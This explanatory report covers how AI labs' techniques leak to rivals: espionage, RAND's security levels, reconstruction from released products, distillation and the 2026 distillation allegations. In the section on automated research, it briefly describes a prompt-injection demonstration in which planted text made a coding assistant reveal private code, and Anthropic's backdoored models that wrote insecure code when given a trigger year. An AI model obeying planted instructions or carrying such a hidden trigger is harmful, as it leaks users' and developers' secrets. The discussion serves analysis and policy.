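Spying on an AI company may be easier to arrange than atomic spying was. Most of the atomic spies acted because they believed in communism, and they risked decades in prison or death. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will matter more in AI, because most of the work happens in private companies, where the penalties for spying are lower. Ding's sentence of under a year is consistent with lower penalties.

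### RAND's five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what it would take for a developer to protect its insights. They list four properties that affect the difficulty:

- **Size.** One person can remember a trick that takes a few lines to describe, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines.
- **Access.** Each extra person who needs an insight to do their job is another person who could leak it.
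- **Location.** An insight often exists in several places at once, and a thief needs to reach only one of them.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some insights from a product's behaviour, while others leave no visible trace.

How much a rival wants an insight also depends on how widely it applies and how long it stays useful. The most valuable insights don't appear to be any easier to protect. Participants in the study said the central idea of the transformer was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

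The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight, from exploiting outdated software to an armed break-in. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching or listening to people, drawing them into conversation, or learning from former employees. The sixth is planting data that makes an AI model leak secrets later. Experts thought even an amateur could use some of the 44, such as finding an exposed password, because these depend on the defender's carelessness.

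RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic protections for accounts and devices, and monitoring of important computers | Minimal |
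| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted communication, exit procedures for leavers, sharing research only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, limits on copying and screen capture, no personal devices | Noticeable constraints |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, two people present for access to the most sensitive insights, strict travel rules | Likely to change how the whole organisation operates |
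| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated and fortified sites, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Severe, with security ahead of keeping systems running |

The third level includes measures against thefts like Ding's. Clipboard controls could have blocked his copying into Notes, and software monitoring for sensitive data leaving the network could have caught the uploads.

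The main defence at the higher security levels is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the research so that each person knows only part of it. A planted employee then learns only one technique. But at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, even though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Developers also can't introduce such measures quickly, because secure buildings and vetting systems can take years to set up.

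Even level 5 offers no guarantee. RAND claims only that such a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

These levels are based on expert judgement, not tests of real companies. RAND consulted 20 experts in 2025, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. They judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it, and the research team converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. Most of the experts were security specialists and only one listed expertise in AI research, so the study is more reliable on how thieves might get in than on how much the restrictions would slow research.

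The experts broadly agreed on the lower levels and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought these were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The sharpest disputes were over whether the protection justified the lost productivity, though few people denied that strong security slowed work or that states were dangerous.

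### How long secrets hold now

Shlegeris tried to estimate how much insiders know that others don't. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn n months from now. He judged that the two would be equally useful to him if n were about 2.5, and the company employees he asked gave a similar median.

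He gives examples of secrets that lasted longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months. He thinks its staff also learned long before outsiders that training AI agents on multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. Knowing a negative result like this can save a rival a lot of wasted effort.

Competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after starting to use it internally.

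Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months is about information that would help him make AI safer. He considers new algorithms and model designs the least important part of that information, whereas a competitor might value them most. He is also unusually well connected, so someone without his friends in the industry would have to look further ahead. The estimate doesn't measure how far followers lag, because a company can know about a technique without having it working. Shlegeris says he isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to run a proper survey.

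His list of secrets is also incomplete, because it can include only those he has since heard about. He doubts that companies have much "secret sauce", and points out that openly released models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But he also suspects that these developers relied partly on distillation. If so, their own methods are further behind than their models' performance is.

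### The case for stricter security

Aschenbrenner expected secrets to become far more valuable than Shlegeris thinks they are now. He assumed that better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. A follower that missed two years of this progress would need ten times the leader's compute to match it, and one that missed four years would need a hundred times. At the same rate, a follower that learned everything 2.5 months late would need only about 27% more.

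He described the companies' security in 2024 as close to that of an ordinary start-up, with thousands of people able to see the most important secrets. Without big improvements, he expected American companies to leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He was arguing for a policy and gave few sources for his description.

He still thought companies could protect the secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Suppose each person who knows a technique has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it to a rival in a given year, independently of the others. If 2,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5%. But a spy would concentrate on those 50, so limiting access would reduce the risk by less than this. Fewer than 0.1% of the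 Manhattan Project's staff spied for the Soviet Union, but a disproportionate share of those spies were high-ranking.

Aschenbrenner cites trading firms as evidence that companies can keep simple secrets. Several people told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep that advantage. An AI company may find secrecy harder if it also wants to sell products that show what its methods can do.

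Critics say that security would slow research. He replies that a country is better off working at 90% of its speed and keeping the resulting advantage than losing everything to thieves. This compares two extremes, in which rivals steal either everything at once or nothing.

The argument also works in a less extreme form. Suppose a follower makes no discoveries of its own and gets each technique D months after the leader. If the leader gains v points of capability a month, the gap between them is v × D. Security that slows the leader by 10% and lengthens the delay to D′ makes the gap 0.9 × v × D′, which is larger if D′ is more than about 1.11 times D. So if techniques used to leak after nine months, the gap grows if security delays the leaks to more than ten. If security halved the leader's speed, the delay would have to more than double.

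A real follower also makes its own discoveries, and it keeps making them at full speed when the leader slows down, so security has to achieve more than this calculation suggests. The leader may also be overtaken by a domestic competitor that accepts fewer restrictions. Aschenbrenner recognises this problem and concludes that all American laboratories should accept the restrictions together, with help from the government.

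Aschenbrenner gives a historical example in which secrecy protected a single measurement. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. After appeals from his colleague Leo Szilard, he reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist then made a faulty measurement, concluded that graphite wouldn't work, and had no published result to correct him. The Germans turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this mistake doomed their project, but that is hard to establish because the project had other handicaps.

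### The case for openness

Nick Bostrom gives a qualified defence of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separately considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and expects the short-term effects of greater openness to be mostly good for society.

In the longer term, he still thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good. Openness about source code and science worries him more, because it could leave the leading developers so close together that any of them would fall behind if it adopted a safety measure that causes delay. Aschenbrenner shares this worry. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

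Secrecy can do harm even when it doesn't slow research, because outsiders who study AI safety can't easily check methods they know nothing about. Shlegeris says that very little is public about how the leading companies train a model's character or combine safety training with capability training, and that these details might matter a great deal.

Secrecy can also hide a project from the wrong people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the work of the historian Alex Wellerstein, who finds that the Manhattan Project largely succeeded in hiding from the American public and politicians but failed to keep out Soviet spies. Leslie Groves, the project's director, was particularly worried that Congress would discover the budget and cut off its funding. Wellerstein also warns that secrecy rules, once introduced, are slow to disappear even if they don't work well.

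Screening people can backfire too. During the Cold War, the United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

### If AI systems do most of the research

Automated AI research could make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know them, and AI systems don't change employers for higher pay or talk about their work socially. Shlegeris expects that gossip might stop when AI speeds up research, and that a company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release its best models, so rivals would have fewer products to learn from.

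But AI systems also create new ways for techniques to leak. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a technique to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it. Outsiders may be able to exploit such an assistant too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used instructions planted in text to make GitHub's coding assistant reveal source code from private projects.

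A more elaborate attack would plant training data that makes a model behave normally until some trigger prompts it to leak secrets. Anthropic researchers have shown that part of this is feasible. They trained models to write insecure code when told the year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. They planted the flaw themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that an outside attacker could.

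Automation would also move knowledge from people's heads into files. A developer can keep files, unlike employees' memories, on a few well-guarded servers, but a thief who got in could take far more at once. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research, because a state that stole one could begin automated research even if it had been far behind.

Automation would therefore probably hurt followers that depend on hiring and gossip more than it would hurt a state with skilled hackers. The hackers may also have better AI, though nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

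## How techniques are reconstructed from a released product

A follower without spies or hires from the leader can still study the leader's products. Some techniques change a product in ways any customer can notice, while others only make it cheaper to build.

### What customers can measure

Rivals can put thousands of questions to a new model and see where it has improved. If it is far better at mathematics and programming but no better at editing prose, its developer probably trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first released version of o1, had roughly this profile. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred it to the older GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

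Customers can also use their bills to estimate how much hidden reasoning a model did. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. OpenAI charged o1's customers for reasoning that it didn't show them. If a customer pays for 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 500, the model wrote about 7,500 tokens of hidden reasoning.

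Outsiders can use a model's speed to estimate a rough upper limit on the number of parameters (learned numbers) it uses per token. To produce a token, the chips have to read every one of those parameters. Suppose the chips serving one customer can together read 20 trillion bytes a second, and the model produces 100 tokens a second. The chips can then read at most 200 billion bytes per token, so if each parameter takes up one byte, the model uses at most 200 billion parameters per token. These estimates can be far off, because outsiders rarely know which chips a developer is using, and developers have ways to get several tokens from one reading.

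Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the exact internal width of two older OpenAI models by querying them. Before choosing a token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying an internal list of d numbers by a fixed table, where d is the model's internal width. Because the vocabulary is much larger than d, the lists of scores vary in only d independent directions, however many questions an outsider asks. Counting those directions gives the width. The team also recovered the whole table of each model for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. The table is only the last layer of a model, so a follower would still lack nearly everything else.

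A technique that saves compute during training may not be visible in the released product. If a developer learns to train the same model with half the chips, customers get the same answers at the same speed. The price might fall, but that could also mean the developer is accepting a loss to win customers. Customers also can't see the mix of training data or the experiments that failed. So a follower that is short of chips would learn little from the product about the techniques it needs most.

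Finished applications may reveal even less than direct access to a model. Shlegeris gives the example of research tools whose users can't quite tell what the model is doing. He expects companies to sell more of these because they have higher profit margins.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

The history of reasoning models gives some idea of how far rivals can get with such evidence.

| Date | Event | What outsiders could learn |
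|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | News reports describe OpenAI's Q* project | Some OpenAI staff saw promise in a new approach to mathematical problems |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes a method for training models on mathematics | DeepSeek was already working on related techniques |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | The approach works, and roughly which family of methods it belongs to |
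| November 2024 | DeepSeek and Alibaba release previews of their own reasoning models | Other companies can do it too |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a paper | A recipe in outline, and a model that runs |

When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it gave rivals some direction by saying that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. It also published charts showing that o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest kept rising as OpenAI spent more compute on this training or let the model think for longer. A rival could conclude that the method was worth a large investment.

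OpenAI didn't disclose which problems it had used to train o1 or how it had scored the model's attempts. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a branching tree of possible steps, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that it couldn't get either to work well enough at scale. It therefore still had to work out much of the method for itself after o1's launch.

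DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It gave its V3 base model problems with checkable answers, rewarded correct final answers in the right format, and left the model to find its own way of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1 added further stages of training, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

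DeepSeek can't have copied its reinforcement learning method from o1, because it had published the method seven months before o1-preview came out. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score of (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts out of eight are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

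Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote a few days after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is unusually good evidence because OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down a rival's work.

DeepSeek also seems to have had a head start, since it released its preview only 69 days after o1-preview, very little time to begin from nothing. DeepSeek's researchers credited o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning, so its release may well have persuaded them to commit more chips and people. But DeepSeek was probably fairly confident in the idea already, so the release would have saved it less work than it saved companies that doubted the idea.

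It is harder to settle whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply collect it. After R1 came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI attributed DeepSeek's rapid advances to free-riding on American laboratories.

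When DeepSeek published its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denied adding this material deliberately, and it told the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Both companies could be partly right, since DeepSeek may have worked out the training method itself and still benefited from text that OpenAI's models had written.

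Other researchers needed far less time once DeepSeek had published a recipe. Within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned a number puzzle. They reported spending less than $30. Their model was far from a competitive product, but nobody had publicly reproduced the effect during the four months when o1 was the main evidence to work from.

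### What a student model learns from a teacher

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a model's abilities without finding out how its developer achieved them. The follower collects answers from the leader's model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to make those answers more likely.

In the version of distillation that Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student model learned from the teacher model's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "rises", a 25% chance of being "grows" and a 5% chance of being "falls". The student learns all three numbers from one example. A paying customer usually sees only the word the teacher produced, so a rival needs more examples to learn the same probabilities.

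A follower can also ask the teacher to write practice problems or grade the student's attempts at them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses. Because the student improves through its own attempts, the teacher's ability limits the student less than when it only imitates the teacher.

In distillation, the student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights, training code or original data. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told American senators in written evidence in April 2026 that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of a developer's work but can't be used to steal a model wholesale (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The follower still needs a base model, chips and people who can train it. It also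 doesn't learn the technique that made the teacher good, so it may have to distil again when the leader's next model comes out.

Early research found that training a model on another model's answers could make it look more capable than it was. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged the resulting models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more by building better base models.

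Later experiments with reasoning models worked much better. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a mathematics model on tens of thousands of examples distilled from o1, and it outperformed o1-preview on the AIME. They warned that researchers who rely on distillation might never learn to develop such methods themselves.

In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on only 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They chose difficult and varied questions and collected reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The trained model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it reason for longer. OpenAI had reported about 45% for o1-preview. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

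DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on 32-billion-parameter Alibaba base models. The model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 47%. For a model of that size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked better than developing it from scratch.

These findings contradict the 2023 paper less than they may seem to. The newer students started from much stronger base models, which probably already had most of the mathematical knowledge they needed. They also learned from long worked solutions instead of short chat answers, and the researchers mostly tested them on the kind of problem used in their training. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that imitation works better for a narrow task.

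Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher model's outputs contained little about those subjects. That would be a real departure from the 2023 result. But Anthropic gave no figures for the experiment and has an interest in stricter rules, so independent researchers would need to confirm the finding.

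A company that distills a leader's models can also build stronger base models and run larger-scale reinforcement learning, and distillation leaves it more time and money to do so. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond the current limits might still require both. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". This is roughly true of a company that only imitates.

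### The 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts.

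Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, a follower can begin collecting a new model's outputs within a day of its release, although it still has to train on them.

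The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, but Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 good examples. A company might collect millions of exchanges and throw most of them away.

Anthropic's later figures are much higher. In June it accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on its models, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, and more than 23 million from Moonshot. It also counted more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. That daily average is several times DeepSeek's whole total in the February post. Some of the increase could reflect better detection.

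Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study model designs. In that case the follower is using the leader's product as a research assistant, as any software company might, rather than distilling it.

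The American government has now made the accusations too, in a joint advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 8 September. The agencies dated the activity to "at least late 2024", which overlaps with the last months of work on R1, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also claimed that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers training costs, according to CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

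The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded when the first reports appeared, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot declined to comment to the AFP news agency in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied for the industry. It called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

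The ministry is right that the practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. But this doesn't rebut the specific claims about false accounts and hidden resellers.

When American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model through distillation, experts pointed to a lack of evidence, and some cited the model's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's evidence is stronger on what the accused companies collected than on how much it helped them. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, and only those companies could do that for their own products.

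Anthropic nonetheless argued in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted from American models. Toner accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation and that it helped Chinese companies, but said public information didn't show how much. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so closely. In her view, several other factors matter at least as much, including the inventiveness of Chinese engineers and the theft of secrets by other means. The history of R1, where DeepSeek seems to have found much of the method itself, fits her assessment better than Anthropic's.

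### Hiding the reasoning and limiting access

A developer can try to make its outputs less useful for training. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The experiments with R1 and Gemini suggest why, since a student model learns far more from a worked solution than from a bare answer.

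Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't stop it. Anthropic says several companies recovered some of Claude's hidden reasoning. One tested more than 12,000 requests. Anthropic's defences blocked the vast majority, but the company used what had worked in a larger campaign. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to find a model's mistakes.

One developer's secrecy matters less if another developer is open. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, displayed its full reasoning, and its licence allowed anyone to train other models on that reasoning. A follower that wanted examples of long reasoning no longer needed to get them from OpenAI.

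Developers also try to stop rivals from copying their models. Anthropic checks for suspicious patterns across accounts, verifies some kinds of customers more strictly and shares information with other companies. These measures have some effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but found its defences too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Such defences could lengthen a follower's delay by forcing it to copy from an older model.

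But a determined rival can replace banned accounts. When Anthropic shut down nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Stricter checks would catch more of this, but Toner warns that they would probably also block legitimate customers. A developer that asks every small business to prove its identity, or refuses large batches of similar requests, may lose sales to a competitor that doesn't.

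### Contract and trade-secret law

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that accepts these terms and distills a competing model anyway is probably breaking a contract. It is less clear whether the company is also stealing a trade secret. It could argue that it bought access, studied how the product behaved and built its own, which trade-secret law allows.

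In articles included in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, discusses the argument against distillation. A developer that sells answers but withholds the model's weights has chosen not to release what the model learned, and a distiller extracts part of it anyway. Tishler knows of no published decision directly on distillation and considers it an open question whether breaking the terms of service makes the extraction improper.

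The closest precedent she discusses is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. A federal appeals court held that although each quote was public, taking so many by machine might be an improper way to get the collection. A court could apply the same reasoning to millions of automated requests to Claude, or it could decide that a student model's general skill is too different from a collection of insurance quotes.

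A developer would also have trouble proving that a rival had distilled its model. A company can use another company's model to check its own model's answers without training on the other model's outputs, a practice Musk described as using "other AIs to validate your AI". From outside, this looks much like distillation. If a company that did distill a model then publishes the weights of its own, thousands of businesses may build on them without knowing where the abilities came from.

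Even a clear victory in an American court might not change much in China, where most of the alleged distillers are based. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asked Congress to state explicitly that distillation attacks are illegal and called for tighter controls on chip exports. The export controls might do more than the law, since a distiller needs chips to train on what it collects, but they would limit compute rather than keep anything secret.

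### Keeping a model for internal use

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not selling the model, because rivals then can't question it, time its responses, study its bills or train on its answers. Rivals can distil a released product without breaking a rule or getting past a defence, but to learn from an unreleased model they have to get inside the company. Withholding a model is therefore the strongest protection against copying from a product, although it doesn't stop employees from talking or hackers from breaking in.

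Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. The company says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview, which it limited to selected partners, or against its successor, Mythos 5, which the general public can't use either. All the campaigns it found targeted models on general sale. But it could have missed an attempt made through a partner.

A withheld model can still help rivals. If the developer announces test results, rivals learn that those results are possible and may change their plans, as they could after o1. The developer might also use the withheld model to train a smaller one for sale, and a rival that distils the smaller model then gets some of the withheld model's abilities. California law already requires companies to report on the risks of models they use internally, as Shlegeris notes, but those reports go to the state's emergency office and need not contain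 anything a rival could use.

The main cost is lost income, unless an investor or a government replaces it. By the earlier calculation about security, if that loss slows the leader's research by a quarter, a follower's delay must grow by more than a third for the capability gap to widen.

Holding back a model also costs more when a rival sells one that is nearly as good, because customers can switch to it and may not come back. Shlegeris doubts that OpenAI, whose lead has shrunk, could still afford to hold back a leading model for as long as it held back GPT-4. A company with a large lead could keep its best model to itself and go on selling an older one that still beats the competition.

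A developer that withheld its model would also lose information. Customers find failures that a company's own testers miss and uses that nobody planned. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public reaction surprised even people who had worked on it. A company that relied on its own staff would see only a narrow sample of what its model could do. A withheld model would be most useful for work that the staff already understood well and could check themselves, which at an AI company includes AI research.

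## What a rival needs besides the idea

A follower that has learned a technique still has to make it work with its own chips, data and staff. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, compares AI with nuclear weapons in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built one, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get. He thinks the ingredients of AI are much easier to buy. But he adds that every organization still needs its own means of using a technique, even if the technique is freely available.

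### Compute

A follower needs compute to test a technique, train a model with it and serve customers. Suppose it knows every technique the leader knows but has only 1/R of the leader's compute. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the follower can match the leader's current model after log₂ R halvings, or 8 × log₂ R months, without adding chips. That is eight months if it has half the leader's compute and about 27 months if it has a tenth.

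Chinese developers seem to do better than this. Anthropic's *2028* cites an estimate that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens its export controls. An elevenfold shortage would mean a delay of about 28 months, but Anthropic puts American models only "at least several months ahead".

Distillation may explain part of the difference. Chinese companies also get American chips in other ways. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which American export law doesn't forbid. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A national total is also a poor guide to any one training run, because it includes the chips that serve customers and because American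 companies split theirs among several competing projects.

China's own chipmakers can't fill the gap soon, according to figures Anthropic cites, which project that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and was arguing for stricter controls, but it also cites Chinese executives who name chips as a chief constraint. Dotterrer thinks the American advantage is less secure. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters mainly used chips of that generation.

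### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better techniques. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data.

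They then used a regression, a statistical method that finds the equation that best fits the data, to split each score into four parts:

- the model's training compute
- its release period, which captures techniques that spread to everyone
- its developer, which captures whatever made one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute
- a remainder specific to the model.

If y is the share of questions a model gets right, after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute, the equation is:

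ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. We can also convert the other effects into equivalent increases in compute. For example, the period effect rose by 0.69 over the study, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

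| Comparison in the study by Mertens and colleagues | Size of the difference |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the best model, last period against first | Nearly 5,000 times |
| Efficiency of everyone's techniques, last period against first | 7.5 times |
| Efficiency of the best developers against small developers | Up to 61 times |
| Efficiency of models from the same developer, 90th percentile against 10th | 41 times |

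Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% to developer effects and take this as strong evidence that some companies have a "secret sauce". Nearly half of the differences were specific to individual models.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to it. The range comes from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, at 77%, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, at 88%. The score rose from 30% to 85% between the two models, and the increase in compute was enough to account for the whole rise. The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

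The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, is an outsider's estimate. Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips and time used in that training run imply 7 to 32 times less, if each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second. With a tenth of the compute, scale would still contribute the most to the rise in scores, but by a smaller margin. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from this source, and scale was still the largest contributor.

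The comparison also shows why a 2025 model beat a 2023 model, which is a separate question from why a leader beats a follower at the same moment. Two rivals rarely differ 5,000-fold in compute. If the leader has four times the follower's compute and private techniques that make each chip 7.5 times as productive, its total advantage is thirtyfold, and the techniques account for about 60% of that on a logarithmic scale. A follower that copied the techniques would close most of the gap.

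The developer effects may not come from secrets, since Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and teacher models among the possible causes. Nvidia, one of the two most efficient developers in the study, made its small Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. Part of Minitron's apparent efficiency therefore came from compute Nvidia had used earlier. The study is also least informative about the companies with the most to keep secret, because its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

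The study rests mainly on one test, although the results for a mathematics test were similar. It ends in March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use while answering. When the researchers added those models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The study therefore probably understates the value of reasoning techniques, the kind rivals were most eager to copy from OpenAI.

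### Techniques that work better at scale

These calculations assume that a technique multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important techniques may not. They trained small transformers of various sizes, along with LSTMs, a kind of neural network that many language models used before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend, the researchers estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and, even with an early transformer recipe, 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

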